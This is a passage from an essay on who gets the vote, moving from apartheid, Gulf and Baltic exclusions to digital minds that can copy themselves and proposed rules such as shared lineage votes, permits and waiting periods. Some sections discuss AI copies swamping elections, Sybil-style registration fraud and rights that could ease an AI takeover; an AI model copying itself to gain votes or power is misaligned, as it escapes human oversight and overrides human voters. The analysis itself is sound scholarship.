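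Miller distinguishes three things that a boundary settles: who votes, where and to whom their decisions apply, and which subjects they may decide. In the ideal case, a group makes decisions for an area that only its members inhabit. The homelands departed from this ideal because the government assigned Africans' votes to other states while keeping its power over everyone living in the rest of South Africa.

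In discussing the old "White Australia" immigration policy, Walzer argued that if desperate people needed the country's empty land, white Australians had to either share the country with them or give up territory to stay homogeneous. White South Africans who wanted a white state faced a similar choice, but their government tried to keep most of the land and the African workers on it. A defensible partition would have required negotiations with African leaders, a fairer division of land, and a choice of citizenship for people on the other side of the line.

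### Loyalty to a hostile state

A state may want to keep people who owe allegiance to a hostile power from influencing its decisions. Supporters of Estonia's 2025 amendment argued this about Russian citizens, and white South African governments made a similar argument about communists. Mill accepted the general idea, since he defended a person's claim to a voice only where using it was "not inconsistent with the safety of the whole".

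The problem is that a passport does not show whether its holder is loyal. A voting rule based on citizenship takes the vote from a Russian citizen who hates Putin but leaves it with an Estonian citizen by descent who favours Russia. A government can target disloyalty more precisely by prosecuting spies, banning foreign money in elections and vetting people for sensitive posts.

Exclusion may also create disloyalty. Mill expected that a person with no vote and no prospect of one would become permanently discontented or stop caring about public affairs. This is a reason to give excluded people some prospect of getting the vote, though it does not prove that having the vote makes people loyal.

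### Mill's fear of the majority

Mill also made a classic version of the argument from number. He feared what he called class legislation, in which a ruling group makes laws for its own immediate benefit and does lasting harm to everyone else. He asked whether a white majority would treat a Black minority justly, "or vice versa", and asked the same about Catholics and Protestants and about the English and the Irish. He thought a poor majority might make the rich pay all the taxes. Such laws could eventually hurt the poor too, but Mill did not think this would stop them, because people usually act on what they suppose their interests to be.

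Mill's "vice versa" weakens the case for exclusion. He expected any group to behave worse once it held unchecked power, and he knew of no oligarchy that had ruled by enlightened self-interest. Excluding a majority leaves a minority in power with the same temptations and fewer people able to restrain it. South Africa's land acts are a clear example of class legislation by a minority.

Mill rejected exclusion as a general remedy. He called it a personal injustice to deny people a voice in affairs in which they have the same interest as others, unless doing so prevents a greater evil. He proposed instead that everyone have at least one vote, and that people with more education or more skilled occupations have two or more. He considered property a bad test for extra votes, and wanted voluntary examinations through which even the poorest person could earn them.

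He also set a limit, which was that people with extra votes must never outweigh the rest of the community. If there are *C* people with *w* votes each, and *E* others with one vote each, the limit is

*w* × *C* < *E*, or *w* < *E* ÷ *C*.

In South Africa in 1978, 4.4 million whites lived alongside about 22.9 million other people, so the limit would have been 5.2 votes per white person. With five votes each, and counting children as voters, the whites would have had 22 million votes, so they would have needed allies to pass anything even if they were unanimous. Mill wanted this kind of balance between labourers and employers, because the fair-minded minority on either side could then decide the result.

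Still, Mill's scheme would not have given white South Africans the lasting advantage their governments wanted. He allowed extra votes only for competence, so whites would have lost that advantage as more Africans went to school. The scheme also requires somebody to judge who is competent, and the judges may belong to the group that benefits.

Mill saw this danger in the rules for the basic vote. He rejected a test of general knowledge because he thought officials would apply it unfairly, as Mississippi's officials did with a different test three decades later. But he wanted every voter to copy a sentence and do a sum, and he would have barred anyone who had recently received poor relief. He insisted that society should first make schooling available to everyone, but even if it had not, he would have made people who could not read wait for the vote. A government could therefore keep a group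 from voting by neglecting that group's schools.

### When being outvoted is a wrong

Goodin writes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that it is hardly surprising that people with the vote resist sharing it, since every new voter dilutes the power of existing ones. Many middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 went on to defend institutions they had once attacked. But dilution cannot be a wrong in itself, because it also happens when citizens' children reach voting age, and women's suffrage roughly halved the weight of each man's vote.

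In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that majority decisions can be fair to the people who lose. Citizens disagree about what justice requires, but they can treat one another as equals in a way everyone can see by giving each person an equal say and guaranteeing basic liberties and an economic minimum. An equal say is most clearly fair when people have roughly equal stakes. Christiano thinks stakes are often roughly equal within a modern state, because almost all of each person's basic interests depend on the same laws, schools and courts.

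On this account, a majority has no authority to violate core democratic or liberal rights. Christiano applies this even to small violations, such as a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. In *The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2008) also argues that a democracy loses some of its authority if it creates a persistent minority, a group that keeps losing.

Suppose citizens vote on ten questions and split 60–40 each time. If they divide independently on each question, a given citizen has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all ten (0.4 to the tenth power). If the same 40% always vote together, they lose all ten. Miller says that political equality fails in such a society, and that a majority which settles every cultural question in its own favour is to that extent undemocratic.

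Losing every vote can therefore wrong a group, although losing a single vote does not. This gives existing citizens a legitimate reason to fear swamping, but it cannot justify excluding others. Residents without the vote can never outvote the citizens, even by joining a dissenting minority of them. Exclusion protects one group from possible permanent defeat by guaranteeing it for another, and in South Africa the excluded group was several times larger.

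### Rights and vetoes instead

A bill of rights can protect a minority without taking away anyone's vote. It can cover speech, religion, association and voting, but not every advantage the minority has enjoyed. Christiano limits the basic guarantees to democratic and liberal rights and an economic minimum, because anything more would be too controversial to count as a public standard of equality. Jobs reserved for whites and most of the extra benefits that Gulf citizens receive would fall outside these guarantees, and a minority is not oppressed when it loses an unfair privilege, even if the loss is painful.

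Rights need someone to enforce them. Mill thought a constitution should make it impossible for rulers to abuse power, rather than rely on their good intentions. Courts can help, but Christiano supports judicial review only where judges reliably strike down violations of basic equality and leave other laws alone, and he is not sure that American judges do.

Rights also do little for a group that keeps losing on ordinary questions. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that strict majority rule can conflict with political equality because large numbers are themselves a source of power. Federalism and other limits on the majority can therefore make a democracy more equal. But federalism works best when the minority lives in one region. Proportional representation gives a scattered group seats but does not stop others from outvoting it.

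A veto can stop them, but a general veto also lets its holders preserve existing injustices. If white South Africans had obtained one in 1994, they could have used it to block land reform. Under a narrower veto, changing the language of schooling might require a majority of each language group, while an ordinary majority could still decide on taxes and roads. The larger group could not decide some matters alone, but it would have more power than under exclusion, which gives it no say at all.

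None of these protections will restrain a majority that is willing to ignore the constitution. But South Africa's whites kept their votes, their civil liberties and most of their property after 1994, even though they had no general veto. This is only one case, but an important one, because fear of majority rule was so strong there.

### All affected or all subjected

The two most common answers to the boundary problem do not depend on the size of a group. Under one of them, the all-affected principle, people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Dahl gave an early version in 1970, and Robert Goodin has taken it furthest. As Song explains, Goodin noticed that we cannot know whom a decision will affect until we know the outcome, which depends on who votes. He therefore included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is practically the whole world.

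Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would instead give people power in proportion to their stakes. Song points out that this might give Latin Americans more say than US citizens over some American trade policies. Miller doubts that having a stake is enough to entitle someone to a vote. Candidates for a job have a great deal at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. He says that people with a stake can usually demand only that those who decide give their interests proper consideration.

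The all-subjected principle gives a say to people who must obey a government's laws. Governments enforce laws by coercion, which can dominate people's lives, and a vote gives them some protection against this. Claudio López-Guerra uses this reasoning to support votes for long-term residents but not for citizens who live abroad. Abizadeh extends it to foreigners outside the country, because border controls coerce them too, and concludes that the democratic people has no natural boundary.

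Miller replies that coercion creates a claim to vote only when it really shapes someone's life. The United States has laws against certain crimes committed anywhere, but most people abroad will never encounter them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in the best version of the all-subjected principle, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

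| Case | Who would have a say if all affected count | Who would have a vote if all subjected count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | All Africans, and people in neighbouring countries that depended on its economy | All Africans living under its laws, including those with homeland citizenship |
| Gulf states | All foreign workers, and families abroad who live on their wages | Foreign workers who have settled, but perhaps not those on short stays |
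| Latvia and Estonia | All residents, and perhaps people in Russia whom Baltic defence policy affects | All settled residents, but not citizens abroad if López-Guerra is right |

People who never left Transkei are a difficult case. If its independence had been real, they would no longer have been subject to South African law, but Abizadeh would still have counted them because South Africa controlled its border with Transkei. In the Gulf, much depends on who counts as temporary. Dahl left "transients" out of the electorate, but a person who has worked in Dubai for twenty years is not a transient in any ordinary sense.

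The all-affected principle has an odd result for the Baltic states, since it could give people in a hostile country a say in how these states defend themselves against that country. The all-subjected principle seems more sensible there. It would have reversed part of the rule of 1992 and 1993, under which descendants of pre-war citizens could vote from Canada or Sweden but most residents of Narva could not.

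### What international law requires

International law follows neither principle and allows a state to limit national elections to citizens. Article 25 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) gives the right to vote to "every citizen", although most of the treaty's other rights belong to everyone. A state may not discriminate among citizens by race, language, religion or national origin, or place unreasonable restrictions on their right to vote.

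The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, said in 1996 that treating naturalised citizens differently from citizens by birth may conflict with article 25. Kuwait and Qatar are parties to the treaty, so their voting restrictions on naturalised citizens are harder to defend under it than their exclusion of foreign workers.

The 1965 UN convention against racial discrimination also requires equal political rights regardless of race, descent or ethnic origin. The committee that monitors it said in 2004 that taking away citizenship on these grounds violates the convention. Apartheid South Africa was not a party to either treaty, but its homelands policy is a clear example of what they prohibit.

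But the 1965 convention does not cover distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, and it leaves naturalisation largely to each state, as long as the rules do not discriminate against a particular nationality. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the International Court of Justice held that the convention's ban on discrimination by national origin does not cover current nationality. A Gulf state can therefore deny the vote to all foreigners without breaching the convention, unless its rules disguise racial or ethnic discrimination.

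Children have a somewhat stronger claim. Article 24 of the ICCPR gives every child the right to acquire a nationality, but does not specify which country must grant it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child emphasizes children who would otherwise be stateless. Under these rules, the locally born children of Baltic non-citizens and of Kuwait's Bidoon have a better claim to citizenship than an Indian engineer's child in Dubai, who can usually acquire Indian citizenship.

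### The arguments without number

Of these arguments, the argument from occupation would weaken the least if the excluded population were only 1% of residents, because a single adult settler would have no better automatic claim to citizenship than half a million settlers. Latvia and Estonia could still have asked adult settlers to apply, live there for some years and learn the language. But the argument would still not apply to the settlers' children.

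Numbers also make no difference to the argument from the worker's consent, which can justify withholding a vote during the first few years of a stay whether a country has a hundred foreign workers or three million. The right of self-government would still let citizens choose immigrants and set reasonable terms for naturalisation. But that right is not evidence that 1% of voters would destroy solidarity, so justifying a longer wait for a larger group would require some evidence that a faster intake would do so.

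The argument from loyalty depends on numbers more than its supporters usually admit. A state could bar former secret police officers from citizenship, as Latvia's law did, even if there were only one. But a few thousand ordinary voters who sympathise with a hostile state could seldom endanger the country they live in, so excluding everyone who holds a certain passport makes sense only if there are many of them and they vote together. Walzer raised a similar question about people committed to destroying liberal politics, whom a state might be entitled to keep out only if their numbers or determination made them a real threat.

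The argument that an excluded people is a separate nation does not depend on how large that people is, if they want their own state and live in a territory they could govern. The apartheid government's version would not pass this test. If Africans had been 1% of the population, the government would have had little reason to invent citizenships for them, and a Xhosa speaker in Cape Town would still have lived under South African law.

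The arguments that remain after these replies can justify a waiting period, a language test that people have a fair chance to pass, or disqualifying individuals for what they have done. They cannot justify Latvia's former practice of passing non-citizen status from parents to children, or denying someone who has worked in Kuwait for thirty years the right to stay after losing a job.

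## Why copyable minds change the arithmetic

In most of the cases so far, giving people the vote could not have changed how many of them there were. Enfranchising Black South Africans in 1978, for example, would not have created more of them. But a digital mind is software, and anyone with its files and enough hardware could copy it. If every copy had a vote, people who wanted votes would have a reason to make copies.

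### The copy-or-vote problem

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the legal scholar Ryan Calo posed this problem as a thought experiment he called the "Copy or Vote Paradox". A machine announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can refute it. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". It claims the right to copy itself, since it knows no other way to reproduce. Its copies then ask to be counted when states receive seats in Congress, and eventually they demand the vote. Granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government, so Calo asks whether the machine should lose its right to copy or its right to participate.

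The demand about Congress would matter even if the copies never voted. States receive seats in the House of Representatives based on their number of residents, including children and non-citizens, and after the 2020 census there was about one seat for every 761,000 people. A state whose data centres housed a million recognised copies could gain a seat, and its human voters would fill it. Slaveholding states once gained seats in a similar way, because the Constitution counted three fifths of their slaves toward their populations.

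Calo used the paradox mainly to show how much scholars left out when they focused on a single question about conscious machines. He doubted that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, but this does not settle whether a machine could have a right to vote. He returned to the problem in The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), asking whether an AI that made ten million versions of itself every second should get a vote for each.

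The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if digital minds became an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over property rights and transfer payments. Equal sharing could also dilute benefits even more than it would in Qatar. An equal basic income could fall below what a human needs to survive, toward the much lower cost of running a mind on a computer.

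In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also tentatively proposed that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Their reasoning is hard to fault if every new mind gets a vote.

### How fast the electorate could grow

Human electorates grow slowly. Even Kuwait's foreign population, at its 2025 growth rate, would take almost ten years to double. A newborn takes about 18 years to reach voting age, whereas a new copy of a digital mind could have an adult's abilities as soon as it started running.

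Suppose a country has 250 million human voters and one million digital ones, and the digital population doubles every six months. After eight doublings, or four years, there are 256 million digital voters. In general, if there are *C* human voters and *E* digital ones at the start, the two groups are equal in size after log₂(*C* ÷ *E*) doublings, or just under eight in this case.

| Doubling time | Time for one million digital voters to pass 250 million |
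| --- | --- |
| 1 month | 8 months |
| 3 months | 2 years |
| 6 months | 4 years |
| 1 year | 8 years |
| 2 years | 16 years |
| 10 years | 80 years |

The starting number matters less than one might expect. If the number of digital voters doubled every six months, they would outnumber the humans in nine years starting from a thousand, and in fourteen years starting from one.

Most of the increase in digital voters' share comes near the end. In the six-month case, they are 6% of the combined electorate after two years, 20% after three and 51% after four. A country that elects a president every four years could have hardly any digital voters at one election and a digital majority at the next.

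They could decide elections well before that. If humans split 60–40 and turnout is equal, 50 million digital voters who all back the losing side are enough to reverse the result, by the formula used for human newcomers. The digital population passes 50 million by the end of the third year. If humans split 52–48, 10 million are enough, and the digital population passes that number within two years.

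But copies need hardware. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), an expert survey, uses the working assumption that a digital mind would need about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly as many as a human brain. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak speed close to that. On this assumption, running 250 million minds at once would take about 250 million such chips.

Suppose the digital population grows until it fills the country's hardware at 100 million minds, and hardware capacity then doubles every two years. Digital voters would need about six years to outnumber humans instead of four. If the hardware never grew, they would remain 29% of the electorate, but by voting together they could still overturn any human majority narrower than 70–30.

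Hardware might not limit the number of digital minds for long. The survey report cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms make each calculation about three times as productive each year. At those rates, effective computing power doubles about every three months. But training runs can grow faster than the world's total stock of chips, and digital minds would have to compete with other software for those chips and for electricity.

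### What another voter costs

A political party cannot create adult humans, so it has to persuade existing voters, get its supporters registered or change who qualifies. If digital minds could vote, a party could create new voters by paying for hardware and electricity, and those minds might earn most of that money back by working.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might keep adding copies until wages fall to the cost of running one more. At that point, an owner who wanted extra votes would lose very little by making extra workers. For example, if a copy cost $3,000 a year to run and earned its owner $2,900, a million copies would cost $3 billion a year, but the owner would lose only $100 million.

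Each vote could require even less hardware if the law gave one to every mind that ran on polling day. If a copy needed six minutes to start, vote and shut down, a single machine could run 120 voters in twelve hours. About 2.1 million machines could then outvote 250 million people. Far more hardware would be needed if each voter had to run continuously, so the number of votes that hardware can support depends partly on what the law counts as a voter.

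Copying may also be expensive. The first digital minds might need scarce chips or robot bodies, and participants in the survey also mentioned shortages of capital and energy. If each copy cost $1 million a year and earned nothing, almost no one could afford enough copies to form a national majority.

### Would copies vote alike?

Human voting blocs usually have some dissenters, and events can split them, as the invasion of Ukraine split Latvia's Russian-speaking vote. Exact copies of a mind start with the same memories, values and opinions, so if the original firmly supports a candidate, its copies will too, at least at first.

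Bostrom and Shulman say that copying produces identically motivated agents when the goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they do not refer to whoever holds them. For example, a million copies that want to save a certain forest all want the same thing, but if each copy wants to become rich, their interests compete even though their characters are identical.

Copies of an undecided mind might not vote as a bloc either. Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. If an undecided mind would choose one of two candidates 60% of the time, a million copies choosing independently will split about 60–40.

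Copies also diverge as they have different experiences. Suppose that among copies made at the same time, the gap between majority and minority opinion halves every six months, from 100 points to 50 and then to 25. The gap across the whole population depends on how the owner makes new copies.

If every new copy comes from the original file, then after each doubling half of the population is brand new, a quarter is six months old, an eighth is a year old, and so on. The overall margin stays at about 67 points. Against humans who split 60–40, the copies need three and a half years to win instead of three, so divergence barely helps the humans.

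If each mind instead copies itself as it is now, its copies inherit its changed opinions. The population doubles every six months while its margin halves, so its net votes stay at one million. After four years there are 256 million digital voters, almost evenly divided.

Companies today start many copies of an AI system from one saved file, which is closer to the first case. An owner could also delete copies whose opinions had changed and replace them with new ones. If digital minds were persons, deleting them for this reason would amount to killing voters for changing their minds.

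Sharing a mind is also a political weakness. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on one copy to find its psychological vulnerabilities, then use them against all the others. A campaign could similarly test arguments on one copy and use the persuasive ones on the rest. All the copies descended from one original might then switch sides at once, which could make elections less predictable without giving any one party lasting control.

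### An electorate that money can enlarge

Rulers have tried to add loyal voters before, as in Kuwait, where the newly registered Bedouin later joined the opposition. The maker of a digital mind might be able to choose its loyalties and test them before making the first copy.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by paying for the most "voting-clones". Suppose a voting copy costs $1,000 and two rivals spend $2 billion and $1 billion on copies that support them. The richer rival gains a million more votes than the other without persuading anybody. Campaign spending already gives the rich more influence, but voters can ignore advertisements.

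A digital candidate could supply its own supporters. *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, a post on the writer Eric James Stone's website, describes a hypothetical 17-year-old AI that wants to be president and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is old enough to run and its copies are old enough to vote, so a voting age of 18 would only delay such a plan.

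The possibility of buying voters also makes small groups look more dangerous. A human group that makes up 1% of residents can seldom threaten a majority, but digital minds numbering 1% of the human population could match it in a little over three years if they doubled every six months. A government might refuse the vote to the first few digital minds because their owners could later make many copies of them, even if the minds had no wish to copy themselves.

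### How many voters is one mind?

All of these calculations assume that the voters can be counted, an assumption Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) question in *Artificial Persons*. One person, one vote works for humans because each person has one body and stays the same individual from one election to the next. An artificial person might split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, or restore itself from an earlier saved version. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains or how many votes it should have.

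A mind that can copy itself could split into a thousand copies on the morning of an election. Each copy could read about different candidates, vote, and then merge back into a single mind that remembers all thousand ballots. A count would find a thousand voters at noon but only one at midnight, and the mind could plan around whatever time the law set for counting. In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters" and treats them as a challenge to equal individual rights.

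Better measurement may not solve this. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that the number of conscious subjects in a system could be a fraction or have no definite value. An election authority would still have to choose a whole number, and its choice could decide the result.

Existing AI systems can already be counted by trained model, stored copy or running instance. Separately trained models may have different values. A stored copy is a file that does nothing until someone runs it, and a running instance is the model at work, for example in one conversation. One chip can handle many conversations at once, and one conversation can pass through many chips, so counting hardware does not match counting conversations. The software may also switch between models partway through a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares ways of identifying individuals in large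 language models, the systems behind chatbots, and favours treating each model's part in a conversation as a separate individual.

A hypothetical company has two models and 500 stored copies of each. The models run on 50,000 chips and are holding a million conversations, 100,000 of which have used both models.

| What the law counts | Voters |
| --- | --- |
| Separately trained models | 2 |
| Stored copies | 1,000 |
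| Chips in use | 50,000 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 |
| Each model's part in each conversation | 1,100,000 |

Counting trained models would make it much harder to buy votes, because training a new model costs far more than copying a file. But it could be unfair to copies that had lived separately for years and become different people. Counting stored copies seems least plausible. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character encoded in a model's files is only a potential mind until a conversation brings it into being. A file that has never run is a bit like a person not yet born. But if a digital person has lived for ten years and somebody pauses it the day before an election, it looks more like a voter in a coma, and pausing it could be a way to steal its vote.

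### What experts forecast in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, professional forecasters, philosophers and cognitive scientists. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median participant gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040.

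Participants then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of various numbers of humans.

| Welfare capacity equal to that of | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
| --- | --- | --- |
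| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

Between the second and fifth years, the medians imply a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the million digital voters in the earlier example would outnumber 250 million humans in under two and a half years, so a six-month doubling time is not extreme by this group's standards. But the medians measure welfare capacity rather than the number of minds, and a few minds with very great capacity could account for much of it. The means are far higher than the medians because some participants expected growth to take centuries.

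The forecasts probably lean toward fast growth for two other reasons. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups, so their sample likely overrepresents people who find the subject plausible or important. Participants also had to assume that someone creates a digital mind by 2040, even if they thought this unlikely, and if that happens, such minds are presumably fairly easy to make.

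The survey also covered politics ten years after the first digital mind. The median participant gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote, but expected only 30% of citizens to support civil rights for them. If citizens alone decided, as they did in Luxembourg in 2015, they would probably refuse to grant those rights.

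### What would have to be true

The fear of digital swamping is warranted only if copying is cheap, the copies have a good claim to vote, the law gives each of them a full vote, and they want something that most humans oppose.

Today's systems probably lack such a claim. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds largely hypothetical, and says that current AI could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or AI meets their requirements in some non-obvious way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply the test of the philosopher John Rawls, who based political equality on two capacities: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They think current AI has neither in the necessary form, and that future systems will have them only if developers deliberately build them in. They add that a person exercises these capacities over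 a whole life. A copy that existed for six minutes on polling day would therefore have a weak claim, even if it were conscious.

A future system could have a much better claim to a vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an adult human's. She has no say in the laws and economic rules she lives under, and her developer does not even let her form political opinions. If people are entitled to vote because they are subject to a government's laws, it is hard to see why Emma should be an exception. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such a system would not need to be conscious to count as a person, though they doubt that it should have exactly the same rights as a human.

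We may not be able to tell whether a particular system qualifies as a person. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, warns that treating doubtful cases as persons could sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing to do so could gravely wrong real persons. Copying makes either mistake much larger, because a country that misjudged one system might give political power to 250 million copies that aren't persons, or deny it to 250 million that are.

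Digital people could have some protections without the right to vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. But it warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. For instance, copies that could own property might pay for more copies.

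Even a digital majority with full voting rights might not regularly outvote humans. Digital minds would have little direct stake in hospitals or school meals, so they might split on these questions or not vote. They would care more about electricity prices, ownership of data centres and the rules for deleting software, and could easily conflict with humans on these issues. Bostrom and Shulman think people should prefer to create minds whose wishes do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. If developers managed this, digital voters might support mostly the same policies as humans.

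There might also be enough wealth to satisfy both sides. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could make the world so rich that humans would do very well with 0.01% of all resources. Humans could then lose every vote on how to use the other 99.99% and still live far better than they do now, as long as the majority never voted to take the humans' share.

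## Voting rules proposed for minds that can be copied

If every running copy of a digital mind had a vote, most political power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. If no digital mind had a vote, humans would stay in control but might wrong minds as capable as their own. Most of the possible rules fall in between, limiting how many votes a group of copies has, how many copies anyone can make, how soon a new mind can vote, or which rights it has. Another approach is to design new minds that want humans to keep their privileges.

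These proposals are sketches, and Shulman and Bostrom give most of theirs only a sentence or two. Some resemble rules that South Africa, the Gulf states, Latvia and Estonia applied to people, though Shulman and Bostrom don't make those comparisons.

### One vote for a whole lineage

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, anyone who did so might have to share their vote with the duplicates. For digital minds, all the copies descended from one original mind would share one vote. As a possible justification, they say that we hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two copies of a digital mind may be more closely related than a person is to their much younger self. Copies might therefore share some rights and responsibilities too.

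Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and one digital mind that runs as 20 million copies.

| Rule | Digital votes | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every copy has a vote | 20,000,000 | two thirds |
| The lineage shares one vote | 1 | one in 10,000,001 |
| The lineage gets the square root of its number | 4,472 | 0.04% |
| 20 million slightly different minds each register as new | 20,000,000 | two thirds |

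If all copies of a mind share one vote, a party would gain no votes by paying for another million copies. The copies could hold an election among themselves to decide how to cast the vote. Or the state could count fractions, so that a group of copies that split 60–40 would add 0.6 of a vote to one side and 0.4 to the other.

The rule fails if an owner can pass copies off as new minds. Before starting each copy, the owner could give it a new name, a few different memories and a different taste in music, but leave its political views unchanged. If the copies then legally count as 20 million new minds, they again have two thirds of the votes. Computer scientists call this kind of fraud, in which one actor poses as many, a Sybil attack. Newark, Delaware, had a similar problem when it let companies that owned property vote in local referendums. In 2018 one property manager voted 31 times on behalf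 of different companies, and the city later changed its rules.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) deals with Sybil attacks by admitting only natural persons, with one vote each. This rule would exclude every digital mind, including honest ones. The proposal also requires that people who have lost all their documents, and even their memory, be able to establish a new identity. They would still have one body to register, whereas a digital mind that lost its records would have no comparable way to show that it was not an extra copy.

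The square-root rule in the table is a compromise in which a lineage's votes grow more slowly than its numbers. But if the 20 million copies registered as two lineages of 10 million, they would have about 6,325 votes instead of 4,472. No formula based on numbers alone can remove both the reward for making copies and the reward for registering them as separate lineages. Let *f*(*n*) be the votes of a lineage of *n* copies, and let a single mind have one vote, so *f*(1) = 1. Removing the reward for making a second copy requires *f*(2) to be no more than 1, but removing the reward for registering the two copies separately requires it to be at least *f*(1) + *f*(1) = 2.

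If related minds had to share a vote, officials would need to find out which minds are related. Comparing files would not be enough, because an owner could slightly change every number in a file without changing how the mind votes. Comparing opinions would be worse, since it would take votes away from unrelated minds that happened to agree. A register of each mind's origins looks more workable, but it relies on developers to be honest. A strict register could also be far too broad, because if thousands of companies built digital people from the same freely available model, all of those people might have to share a vote.

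Sharing one vote among all copies of a person also gives opponents a reason to copy someone. If a thief ran 999 stolen copies of a digital citizen, the citizen's share would fall to a thousandth of a vote. If the law left stolen copies out of the sharing, it would have to either give them votes of their own, which would encourage staged thefts, or give them none, although they had done nothing wrong.

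Making copies share one vote does little harm when they are only minutes old, but it becomes harder to defend as they live apart. After thirty years with different jobs, friends and beliefs, the 20 million copies would be separate people, yet they would still share a single vote, which nobody asks of identical twins. The closest historical precedent is probably South Africa's separate roll of 1936, on which Africans in the Cape elected three members no matter how many of them qualified to vote. Unlike those voters, the copies began as one mind, which is a reason to treat them as one at first. A fairer version would give each copy its own vote after some years of separate life, but an owner willing to wait could still create a majority.

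### Permits and bonds

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden debris into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. They expect society would restrict this, because a few people making children they could not support would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or get one of a limited number of permits. Similar rules could apply to digital minds.

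A quota of permits caps the number of new minds, while a bond only makes each one more expensive to create. If a copy costs $3,000 a year to run and the bond covers 20 years, a million copies require $60 billion in advance, which few groups could raise. But if the copies supported themselves and the creator got the bond back, the creator would have paid only the interest on that money for their votes.

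If holders can sell their permits, the richest buyers choose the new voters. If officials hand permits out, the governing party can favour minds that support it. Developers could also evade the rules by making copies abroad or in secret. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of the search. This might protect privacy if everyone could trust the inspector's software. But a government that could look inside every computer would have great power over the digital people running on them.

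Limits on copying have one moral advantage over limits on voting because they take no vote away from anyone who exists. Walzer likewise puts the restriction at the point of entry in his view of immigration, which holds that a country must offer citizenship to the people it admits. Copying permits would still restrict the reproductive freedom of existing digital minds. A mind that could have descendants only by copying itself would lose more than a human who could not use the baby machine.

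Bostrom and Shulman also give reasons for such limits that are unrelated to elections. Without them, a universal basic income could not last, and firms or states might create minds that would not have good enough lives. These are good reasons, but they could also serve as a pretext. The minimum salary that Gulf states require for sponsoring relatives works rather like a bond, and it helps keep low-paid foreigners from settling.

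Some developers would mass-produce copies illegally. To reduce the incentive, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that these copies might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This resembles the Baltic argument that an unlawful act should not create rights against its victims, and it has the same weakness, because it penalises those who did not commit the offence. Punishing the maker and delaying the copies' right to vote, rather than denying it permanently, would burden the copies less.

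### Cut-off dates, waiting periods and quotas

A legislature could give the vote only to digital minds that existed on a certain date. Latvia and Estonia used a 1940 cut-off, but they also included the descendants of people who qualified. If copies could inherit the vote in the same way, a cut-off would not limit the number of voters. If they could not, a copy with all the memories of an existing voter would have no vote, even if it started running only a day after the cut-off. Announcing a future date would also set off a rush to make copies before then. The Baltic date could not have that effect because it was already fifty years in the past.

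Latvia's windows, which opened naturalisation to one group after another, are a closer model for a waiting period. During the wait, a digital mind could show that it lasts, has fairly stable values and has lived apart from its other copies. The wait would also rule out voters who existed for only six minutes on polling day. But, like a voting age, it would only delay an owner who started 20 million copies on the same day. The owner could leave them switched off for most of the wait, unless the law counted only running time.

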